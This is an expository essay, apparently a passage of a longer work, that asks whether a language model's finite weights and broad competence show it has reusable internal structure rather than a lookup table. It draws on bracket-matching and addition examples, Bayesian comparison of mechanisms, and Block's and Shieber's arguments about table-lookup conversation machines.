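# Compression and unbounded generalization as grounds for inferring internal structure in language models

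## What a language model stores and what counts as internal structure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use such programs to answer questions, translate, summarise and write software, but no programmer wrote the rules for doing these things. A training process adjusted a very large set of numbers until the program predicted text well. Some researchers think the resulting model mostly stores and recombines fragments of its training text. Others think it contains organised working parts, and some of them argue that its behaviour alone shows this, because no store of fragments could be large enough to produce that behaviour. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of what a model is made of and careful use of words such as "mechanism" and "representation".

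### Tokens, weights and training

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The pieces need not make linguistic sense. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but "941" as two.

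Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, a good model gives "mat" a high probability after "The cat is on the". To produce a passage, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Training scores each prediction with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a token given a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for one given 1/8, and zero for one predicted with certainty. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance, and training repeatedly adjusts them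 by small amounts to lower the loss. Developers usually add a further round of training in which human ratings of the model's answers guide the adjustments. The weights then stay fixed, though the model can still pick up a new task from a few examples in its input.

Almost all current language models arrange their weights in a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion, which is how the vector for "it" can take on information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the result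 into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors, called activations, vary with the input, but the model computes them with the same weights every time.

DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, gives the figures for its model V4-Pro. It has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers, of which 49 billion take part in processing any one token, and its training text ran to 33 trillion tokens. Its vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, and it accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. With 128,000 choices at each position there are about 2 × 10^15 possible inputs of only three tokens, already more than a thousand times the number of weights. The number of possible inputs of full length has about 5.1 million digits. Nearly all of these are gibberish to which no sensible reply exists, so the figure greatly overstates what the model has to cope with. But the meaningful remainder is also far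 too large for anyone to list, and the weights do not grow to accommodate it. (How much training text a given number of weights can hold, the model's memorization capacity, is something that researchers can measure.)

### One task solved in three ways

Systems that give the same answers can work differently, as a small task shows. The task is to tell whether a string of round brackets is balanced, meaning that each opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) gives `()(())` as a balanced string and `)()((` as an unbalanced one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) states the exact condition. The string must contain as many opening as closing brackets, and the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

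A lookup table stores a separate answer for each possible input and computes nothing. For strings of exactly 10 brackets, it needs 1,024 entries. Each additional bracket doubles that number, so at length 40 the table needs about 1.1 trillion. A smaller table could list only the balanced strings and reject all others, but it would still need about 6.6 billion entries at length 40. A table that stops at length 40 also has no entries for strings of length 42. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same point with the school multiplication table, which runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and doesn't include 13 × 12. Philosophers use the name Blockhead for an imaginary lookup table that covers whole conversations.

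A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on a limited range of inputs, for reasons that do not hold generally. For example, one heuristic for checking whether brackets are balanced is to accept any string that begins with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one and contains equal numbers of the two. This rule is always right on strings of up to five brackets. At length 6 it gets one of the 64 possible strings wrong, `())(()`, whose third bracket has nothing to close. At length 40 it accepts about 35 billion strings, fewer than one in five of which are balanced. Yet in a test on random strings of that length, the rule would be right about 97% of the time, because most random strings have unequal numbers of the two brackets and the rule correctly rejects them.

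Unlike both of these, an algorithm in the sense used here is a finite procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, however long. (Some writers, including Yetman, use the word more loosely and count table lookup as an algorithm.) For checking whether brackets are balanced, a counter is enough. It starts at zero, adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The procedure rejects the string as soon as the count falls below zero, and accepts it if the count ends at zero. On `())(()` the count runs 1, 0, −1, so the procedure rejects the string at the third bracket. Apart from its instructions, it has to store only the count, which fits into 20 bits for a string of a million brackets. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the same idea as a path that steps up for each opening bracket and down for each closing one, so that a string is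 balanced if its path ends at ground level without ever going below it.

Transformers can do something close to this, although they process all positions of a string in parallel. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a hand-written construction from 2021. In one version of it, the first attention layer takes an equally weighted average over all brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The output at each position is the bracket depth (opening minus closing brackets) divided by the position. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so later layers could detect whether the count has dropped below zero. In the construction itself, a second attention layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether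 training finds them.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A claim about behaviour concerns which output a system gives for which input, while a claim about mechanism concerns the steps that produce the output. On strings of up to five brackets, the table, the heuristic and the counter behave identically, so no test on those strings could distinguish them. The problem is general because, as Yetman notes, a lookup table can realise any finite function that a more sophisticated process can. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction, which philosophers and machine-learning researchers now use, between the computational level (what a system computes), the algorithmic level (by what procedure) and the implementational level (in what physical or numerical medium).

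Li and colleagues showed that a real network's accuracy may not reveal the mechanism behind its answers. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, using only strings on which the full condition for balance agreed with the simpler rule that the numbers of opening and closing brackets be equal. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, but the models differed on strings such as `))((`, where the two rules disagree. Some accepted these strings, in line with the equal-number rule, others rejected them, and a small group went by the first bracket alone. That group must have done something else on the familiar strings, because checking only the first bracket would misclassify half of the unbalanced ones.

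Whether a rule counts as a heuristic depends on the task. The equal-number rule is a heuristic for checking balance, but it is an always-correct algorithm for deciding whether two numbers are equal.

Large models need not fit under one heading either. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models did simple arithmetic. They found many individual neurons (single activation values) that each responded to a limited pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, so it added a little support for the answer 158 to 226 − 68. Together, enough of these small contributions usually singled out the right number. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a stored table of answers or the column subtraction that children learn. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding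 in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat mixtures as the normal case. On their account, little can be inferred about how a model predicts the next token from the fact that it was trained to do so, and a single model may combine memorized fragments, heuristics and more general procedures.

### Internal structure and representation

Internal structure means parts or states inside a system that serve many inputs and help cause its outputs. Each entry in a lookup table helps cause an output but serves only one input, so a pure table has no internal structure in this sense. The counter does have internal structure, because its single number serves every string. The bracket heuristic also has some, because it compares the same two totals for every string, but it still gets long strings wrong. Showing that a system has internal structure therefore falls well short of showing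 that it has the right algorithm.

Some sceptics describe language models as a looser kind of table, one that returns the answer for the most similar stored input when there is no exact match. Yetman illustrates this with an English-to-French translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is not among its stored words, but it shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator produces *chaton*. Yetman replies that the categories such a system uses to sort its inputs are plausibly representations of features of those inputs. That seems right, and it makes this form of scepticism much weaker than it sounds. A system that compares every new word with the same stored features is performing a computation that reuses parts.

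Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues for a stricter notion, on which a state must carry information about some property and the system must use that information to perform its task. Yetman's conditions are much the same on these two points. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is their mutual information, H(z) − H(z|R), where H(z) is the uncertainty about z and H(z|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. In this sense, smoke carries information about fire, and the state of the counter carries information about bracket depth.

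Almost everything correlates with something, however, so carrying information is a weak condition, and the requirement that the system use the information rules out most candidates. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets even if its owner only ever uses it to soak up spilled milk. A bracket checker could likewise keep an accurate count of the current bracket depth in memory that no later step reads. That count would represent nothing for the checker, even if an observer could read the depth from it perfectly.

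We can test whether a system uses a state by changing that state and observing what happens. If the counter stands at 2 after `((` and someone sets it to 3, a system that uses the count as a measure of depth will reject `(())` and accept `(()))`, as if it had read one more opening bracket. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the researchers had found a pattern of activation that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

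Philosophers disagree about whether more is needed. Harding adds that a state must be capable of misrepresenting, because we talk about representations partly to explain a system's mistakes. Yetman leaves this condition out. A driver who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct. The two shared conditions are enough for the inference from behaviour to structure.

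A language model has a fixed and limited set of weights, yet it responds competently to far more inputs than those weights could store answers for. The inference is that it must work out its answers with internal structure that it reuses across inputs, and that we can know this from its behaviour alone.

Whether internal structure can be inferred from behaviour matters because anyone with access to a model can test its outputs, but few people can look inside the strongest ones. Millière and Buckner point out that outsiders cannot analyse the activations of closed models such as GPT-4, whose weights the developer has not released. Some developers publish their weights, as DeepSeek does for V4. Kimi has announced K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, while conceding that K3's overall performance trailed the most powerful proprietary models. Having the weights is only a first step. According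 to Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, researchers still have to treat language models largely as black boxes, partly because of their scale.

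## The argument from finite weights to internal structure, premise by premise

Writers put the inference from behaviour to structure in different ways, but a full version needs five premises:

1. A model's weights hold a limited amount of information.
2. The model answers correctly over a range of inputs too large for the weights to store the answers.
3. The inputs on which people observe this success are new to the model.
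4. Any system of limited size that succeeds over such a range must exploit regularities that the inputs share.
5. Training finds solutions that exploit these regularities through reusable parts.

People draw conclusions of different strengths from these premises. The weakest is that the model is not a lookup table. A stronger one is that it reuses parts across cases. A still stronger one is that its internal states track the subject matter, and the strongest is that it runs a particular algorithm. Evidence for one of these conclusions is easy to mistake for evidence of the next stronger one.

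Premise 4 is the only one that mathematics can settle. Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 bits and it must answer 1,100 yes-or-no questions. The weights have 2^1000 possible settings, so models of this design can produce at most 2^1000 different patterns of answers. The questions allow 2^1100 patterns, so these models can produce at most one in every 2^100. If the model gets every question right, the correct answers must form one of those rare patterns, and in that sense they share regularities. The proof doesn't show what the regularities are or whether they relate to the subject of the questions.

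Premise 5, by contrast, is about what training produces, not what is possible. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) separates the claim that a language model cannot represent a solution from the claim that it cannot learn one from a feasible amount of data, and finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are of the second kind. One of his examples is a 2020 paper by the linguists Bender and Koller. GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the task was beyond any model that learns from text alone, but GPT-3 completed it the same year.

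*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* generalizes the argument to any program that acts in an environment. The approach is to consider all programs that perform well and are below a certain length, and look for what they have in common. The length limit excludes lookup tables, and whatever regularity makes a shorter program possible is then reflected in that program's structure. According to the essay, this is not yet a theorem, or even a conjecture precise enough to prove or refute.

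### Adding two ten-digit numbers

*when does external behaviour imply interal structure* uses addition to show how much storing answers differs from computing them. A program receives problems such as 234 + 550, in which each number has up to ten digits. There are 10^10 such numbers, so a table of all the sums needs 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 entries. Dropping reversed duplicates such as 550 + 234 only halves this. Each answer takes about 34 bits, so the full table would take more than 400 million terabytes. To store it, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have to fit about 60 million entries into each of its weights.

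The carrying procedure that children learn for addition can be written in a few lines. The child starts at the right-hand column with a carry of 0, adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries 1 if the result is 10 or more. The child then moves one column to the left and repeats, writing down any remaining carry after the last column. The procedure does need a table of sums such as 7 + 8 = 15, but that table has only 200 entries (ten digits by ten digits by two values of the carry), and the procedure reuses it in every column.

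Partial rules lie between the two. Suppose a system works out the carry into each column by looking only at the two columns to its right. It makes a mistake only when a carry has to travel through two or more neighbouring columns whose digits add up to 9, as in 9,999 + 1. On random numbers of up to ten digits, this rule is right about 96% of the time. Looking at one column gives 65%, and looking at three gives 99.7%. The two-column rule's accuracy falls to about 64% on random 100-digit sums and about 1% on 1,000-digit sums.

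Researchers disagree about where real models fall on this scale. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the dispute as being over whether models use a digit-by-digit procedure or a collection of heuristics. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, had not learned the general rules that the researchers expected of a model good at addition.

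### What each conclusion needs

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the model is not a table. We need premise 3 because people only ever test a sample, and a table covering just that sample might easily fit into the weights. If we knew premise 2 for certain, we could drop premise 3, because no table of the required size would fit, whatever the training data contained.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how many correct answers would show that a program is not a lookup table, without assuming that the inputs are new. If k inputs and their k outputs are all different, a table needs at least 2k log₂(2k) bits to store them, even with the best possible code. A program of a million bits therefore cannot be a table once it has answered about 31,400 such inputs correctly. For V4-Pro, at 16 bits per weight, the number would be about 330 billion. Nobody runs tests of that size, so in practice the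 argument depends on the inputs being new.

Even a well-supported version of this conclusion is compatible with a lot of table lookup. The discussion of the same essay includes a program that finds the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square in a list of ten. Most of what the program stores is a lookup table, even though the program as a whole is not one.

The claim that a model reuses parts across cases also needs premise 4. If a system has fewer parts than cases, and its answers depend on its parts, then some parts must serve several cases. Transformers do this by design, since every token passes through largely the same weights. But shared weights can still hold separate memories. Yetman cites work from 2023 in which networks stored individual training examples in overlapping patterns of activation. The reuse that matters is when a state or step does the same job for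 different inputs, as a carry of 1 does after both 7 + 8 and 9 + 6. Premise 4 makes some reuse of this kind very likely, since a system that treats every case separately can't benefit from a shared regularity. How much there is depends on premise 5, because a patchwork of a million narrow rules would also be far smaller than a table of 10^20 entries.

Even together, the five premises don't imply that a model's internal states track the subject matter, because the regularities it exploits may be in the wording of the text rather than in what the text describes. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws of motion. A stenographer could also have shortened them by abbreviating recurring words. Shorthand reuses parts across every page, but those parts correspond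 to words, not to anything about planets.

Yetman makes a similar point with a driver called Maha, whose partner asks her to collect the children from school on her way home. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or taken every right turn, which in that town happens to lead to the school. The habit of turning right is reusable, but it doesn't represent the layout of the streets. To get from reuse to tracking, the argument needs a further premise, that no simpler regularity would have given the same success. This premise becomes more plausible as the tasks become more varied, because turning right is unlikely to get Maha to the dentist and the library as well as the school.

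It is harder still to establish that the model runs a particular algorithm. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives the example of two programs that sort lists. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and does the same to each group. Both return the same sorted list for every possible input, so no test of outputs alone could distinguish them. Running times could, because insertion sort usually slows down much faster as lists grow. But a transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, so its speed is little help in identifying its algorithm. Identifying the algorithm from outputs alone therefore requires a much stronger form of premise 5, in which training finds the simplest solution and researchers can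 tell which solution that is.

### Unbounded competence and very large ranges

A language model accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, so the number of possible inputs is enormous but finite. Some versions of the argument nevertheless appeal to infinity. Bender and Koller, whom Yetman quotes, wrote that a model would need to memorize "infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs.

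Strictly unbounded competence means giving the right answer at every length. Tests cannot show this, because any finite set of results also fits a system that fails at the next length beyond those tested. Tests that sample from a finite range, however large, can support a claim of competence over that range.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, illustrate the point with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Barman and colleagues argue that good results on unfamiliar inputs don't remove this ambiguity, because such results only make the finite record longer. In their tests, models added almost perfectly up to the lengths seen in training,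 but accuracy collapsed on longer inputs.

The objection is sound, but it weakens only part of the argument. To show that the model is not a lookup table, the range of sums only has to exceed what the weights can store, and 10^20 sums are enough. Much the same holds for the conclusion that the model reuses parts across cases. The objection does weaken the claim that the model runs a particular algorithm, if that algorithm is one that works on numbers of every length. On ten-digit numbers, a rule that looks back ten columns for carries gives exactly the same answers as the full carrying procedure.

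*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves that strictly unbounded success would imply some internal structure. It models a decision-making system as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads its input. In any one finite environment, a big enough lookup table can come as close as you like to the best performance, so performance there implies nothing about structure. But if the environment grows without end, and the system's total success grows faster than that of every system that always takes the same action, the automaton must contain at least two separate loops of states, each of which it can repeat any number of times. Those loops are reused parts, and the proof derives them from the system's behaviour and the assumption that it is a finite automaton. However, that behaviour extends over an infinite series of environments, which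 no test can cover.

An unbounded rule can still be a good way to describe finite behaviour. Savitch points out in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* that an automaton with two states can recognise every string of 0s and 1s that contains an odd number of 1s. If it must also reject all strings longer than 1,000 symbols, it needs at least 1,001 states. Savitch calls a finite set "essentially infinite" when dropping the limit shortens its description in this way. Whether a set qualifies depends on the kind of machine used to describe it. For example, a finite set of strings that each consist of a sequence, a marker and the same sequence backwards qualifies for one standard type of grammar but not for finite automata. The case for extending a model's success from ten digits to all lengths therefore depends on what a transformer's weights can express compactly and on whether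 training favours compact solutions, and the test results don't establish either.

### Comparing rival mechanisms

Evidence can favour one mechanism over another without excluding either. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. For two mechanisms M₁ and M₂ and some observed behaviour E,

P(M₁|E) / P(M₂|E) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [P(E|M₁) / P(E|M₂)].

The left side is how many times more probable M₁ is than M₂ after the test. On the right, the first fraction is the same ratio before the test, and the second is how many times more likely M₁ was than M₂ to produce the behaviour.

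In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave four models up to 100 addition problems at each number of digits. Suppose that a model gets 100 out of 100 right on random sums of numbers with up to ten digits, none of which it met in training. The rivals from the worked example predict this result with very different probabilities:

| Mechanism | One random sum right | All 100 right |
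|---|---|---|
| Table with a trillion of the sums | 1 in 10^8 | about 1 in 10^800 |
| Carries from two columns back | 96.4% | 2.6% |
| Carries from three columns back | 99.7% | 73% |
| Full carrying procedure | 100% | 100% |

The row for the table treats its trillion entries as a random selection of all the sums. On these figures, the result rules out the table whatever anyone believed beforehand. It favours the full procedure over the two-column rule by about 38 to 1. That is substantial evidence, but someone who initially thought the two-column rule a thousand times more probable would still think it about 26 times more probable. The ratio between the full procedure and the three-column rule is only 1.4, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

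Choosing problems well helps more than adding more of them. In 4,738,216,095 + 5,261,783,905, a carry starts in the last column and runs through all the others. The two-column and three-column rules get this sum wrong and the full procedure gets it right, so one answer is enough to distinguish the full procedure from either rule. The ten-column rule also gets it right, and no problem with ten-digit numbers can shift the odds between that rule and the full procedure.

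If the 100 sums had been in the training data, a table could have stored them all, and the case against the table would fail. Millière and Buckner therefore want researchers to rule out such contamination. They recommend treating pure memory lookup as a null hypothesis, the default explanation until evidence refutes it, much as psychologists who study animals start from reflexes and simple conditioning. This is a sensible default, but refuting it doesn't show which of the other mechanisms is at work.

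Outside arithmetic, the probabilities are rarely this exact. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the colours, which changed every pairing of code and name but preserved the distances between colours, the figure was 36%. With randomly scrambled pairings it was 13%. If the model had relied on memorized pairs, rotation should have hurt its performance about as much as scrambling did. The result fits better with a model that works from the relations between colours, which is evidence that its internal states track the subject matter. Nobody can say how strong this evidence is to within a factor of ten, because neither hypothesis predicts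 a definite percentage, and some heuristic that nobody has thought of might make 36% just as likely.

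## Why a lookup table could not hold a conversation

A hundred correct sums are enough to rule out a table of sums. Philosophers have mostly argued about a table for a much larger task, ordinary conversation. They consider the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If a table could pass, we could infer very little from sensible conversation about what goes on inside the speaker.

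### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a table in detail. The design starts from the enormous but finite set of sentence sequences that people could type within an hour. A large team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

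The machine stores these sequences on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up. Block also describes a smaller version, a tree in which the programmers write just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The machine follows the branch that matches the conversation so far.

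Block concludes that this machine, the original Blockhead, has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun and stored it for exactly that conversation. Block is arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine has this capacity but no intelligence, so the capacity can't be sufficient, and whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent being to work the way humans do, and Block would count Martians with very different inner workings as intelligent. The machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, and it would be just as unintelligent if the tapes had come about by accident, without any programmers.

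### Counting the conversations

Block's rough count of the sequences starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 sequences. The tree is smaller, because only the judge's 50 sentences create new branches, but it still has 10^750 branches.

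In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) limits the judge to the 10,000 most common words, in messages of up to 500 characters, with a small allowance for invented names and punctuation. This permits about 3 × 10^367 different messages at each turn. McDermott estimates that a tree covering 50 exchanges would have about 10^17,500 nodes, though raising the single-message figure to the 50th power gives closer to 10^18,400. Both numbers far exceed the volume of the observable universe in cubic Planck lengths, which is about 2 × 10^185. The Planck length is the smallest scale at which current physics gives space any definite structure.

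### From a count to a physical limit

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber traces the table argument to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, and calculates how long a conversation could last before the table would be too large to fit in the universe.

The calculation starts with how much information the universe could store. The Planck length is about 10^-35 metres, and storing information in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit in every cube with sides of this length gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. Shieber estimates that the part of the universe that could have affected us since the big bang has a volume of at most 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200 to be safe.

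The table can leave out strings of words that make no sense. Shannon estimated that English carries only about one bit per character, or five bits per word, because so much of it is predictable. Each added word multiplies the number of plausible texts by about 2^5 = 32, rather than the 10,000 that a free choice from McDermott's vocabulary would give. There are about 2^n plausible conversations of n bits, and the table needs an entry for each. Storage of 10^200 bits runs out when 2^n reaches 10^200, at about n = 670. That is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk at 200 words per minute.

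The length of conversation a table can cover depends on the logarithm of its storage, so large errors in the storage estimate make little difference. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover about 800 words, or four minutes. The estimate of bits per word matters more, but even if English carried only one bit per word, 10^200 bits would cover little more than three minutes. In the tree version, only the judge's words count, which doubles these times if both sides talk equally. None of these changes brings the table close to an hour.

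In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber takes into account that the machine also has to fetch its answers. With updated figures, a store the size of the universe would last for 36.6 seconds of conversation, but signals from its far regions would take billions of years to arrive. In a test of 36.6 seconds, only storage within the distance that light travels in that time can affect the replies. A store of that size lasts for just 27.2 seconds, which reduces the usable distance again, and the calculation settles at 27.1 seconds. The age of the universe no longer affects the result. Smaller stores do slightly worse:

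| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal time | 36.6 seconds |
| Everything that signals can reach in time | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

All rows but the last assume one bit in every Planck-sized cube, which is far beyond any conceivable technology. Shieber concludes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorizing machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That matches the last row, but the strict physical limit is closer to half a minute.

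DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up about 2.6 × 10^13 bits at 16 bits per weight. By the same reasoning, a complete table of that size could cover only about 45 bits of conversation, or nine words, even if every bit could serve as storage. Pruss (2024) suggests repairing the Turing test by limiting the machine's memory to about ten times a human's, but a language model's storage already has a known limit.

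The bound applies only if the machine would also have replied sensibly to the many questions that the judge didn't ask. Shieber addresses this condition statistically. Suppose the judge draws k conversations at random from all possible ones and the machine does well in at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all conversations, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A table covering only half of all conversations is hardly more feasible than a complete one, because halving the table is equivalent to shortening the conversation by one bit, or about a sixteenth of a second.

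The weak point is the assumption that judges sample uniformly at random from everything that anyone could say. Real judges ask about the weather or the other speaker's job, so a table of popular questions would do much better with them than its tiny share of all conversations suggests.

### Trading size for structure

Conversation is hard to analyse because nobody can write down the right program for it. Hector Levesque's 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* uses a task for which we can describe both the table and the program. The paper replies to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book. In Levesque's version, someone who can't add has to sum lists of twenty ten-digit numbers by following a book. Book A has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one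 for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with the sum printed at the end. It would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Book B teaches the usual column-by-column method and is the size of a pamphlet.

Each list fits on a single page and each answer has at most 12 digits, so even one short exchange can require more entries than any table could hold. Keeping only part of Book A doesn't help. If the person stored 10^20 of its entries, a random list would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of being among them.

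Levesque infers that anyone who produces the sums must really be adding. This is convincing if the person gets every sum right. But a version of the three-column carry rule would also fit into a pamphlet, and it would give the right sum more than nine times in ten.

McDermott questions a different part of Block's argument, the assumption that a table would obviously have no mind. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind and had to run for only an hour. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, often speed up a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. McDermott extends this kind of rewriting to the whole program. Where the original reads the judge's first message, the new version has a separate branch for every possible message, and the compiler works out Bertha's reply in each branch in advance. It then does the same for each later message,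 until only a table equivalent to Block's remains. No step changes what the program would say, and McDermott finds no step at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent.

This is a weak argument that the table might think, because many small changes can add up to a large one. But it clearly shows what happens to internal structure. The original program stores a single copy of the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb and uses it whenever the subject comes up. The finished table has no store of facts, and his name appears in a huge number of separate branches. So a program's reusable parts can always be removed without changing its behaviour over a fixed length of conversation, provided there is room for the result. Because removing them makes the program enormously larger, a limit on size can provide evidence about structure.

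### What remains of Block's argument

Block anticipated the objection that the lookup table would be too large to build, and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence consists in a capacity for sensible replies is about what intelligence is, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, even if no one could build the machine. Shieber agrees with this in principle. Block also speculated that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

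A defender of the Turing test could add the size limit to the definition, so that intelligence means the capacity to reply sensibly without resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block responds that this concedes psychologism, because it imposes a condition on the internal processing. He is right, but behaviour can show that a machine meets this condition. Given Shieber's very modest assumptions about physics, any machine that can talk sensibly for ten minutes about whatever the judge brings up must meet it. Block's point about the concept of intelligence therefore stands, but we can still infer that no actual machine converses by using a complete table. This argument establishes only the weakest of the four conclusions that people draw from a model's behaviour.

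### Partial tables

Block also saw how a smaller machine might avoid the limit. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could perhaps manage with a few trees and some tricks. The model for the tricks was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out the keyword "father" and replied with a stock question about fathers.

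McDermott objects that nobody has found tricks that would shrink the table substantially, and that good tricks soon amount to ordinary programming. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. A complete table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give. A program can store the name in a labelled location and use one set of branches for all of them. This saves a great deal of space, but the program now has some internal structure, because the same storage location serves many conversations.

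Levesque's Book C comes with a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a short procedure uses the device to add twenty ten-digit numbers one at a time. This system is almost entirely a table, but Levesque still counts it as adding, in base ten billion instead of base ten. The argument that a lookup table would be too large doesn't rule out systems like this, which combine a table with a procedure.

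People who suspect that language models are Blockheads suspect them of using a partial table, with stored answers only to the things people usually ask. Millière and Buckner point out that the training text of a model like GPT-4 includes dialogues by hundreds of millions of people, so it may well contain answers to much of what a judge would ask. A model could do well by repeating those answers, as a student can do well in an exam after finding the answer key online. Lawsuits against OpenAI have documented long passages that its models reproduced word for word. Millière and Buckner nevertheless think the evidence refutes their null hypothesis of memory lookup, because models also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs. Shieber's bound doesn't refute that hypothesis, because it excludes only a machine with a stored answer to everything.

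## Finite means and unlimited sentences in the philosophy of language

Long before language models existed, linguists and philosophers made an argument of the same form about people. A person has a finite brain and hears a finite number of sentences, yet understands sentences that nobody has spoken before. No one could memorize them all, because learning one sentence per second for 80 years would cover only about 2.5 billion, a tiny fraction of the 10^30 sentences in Miller's estimate.

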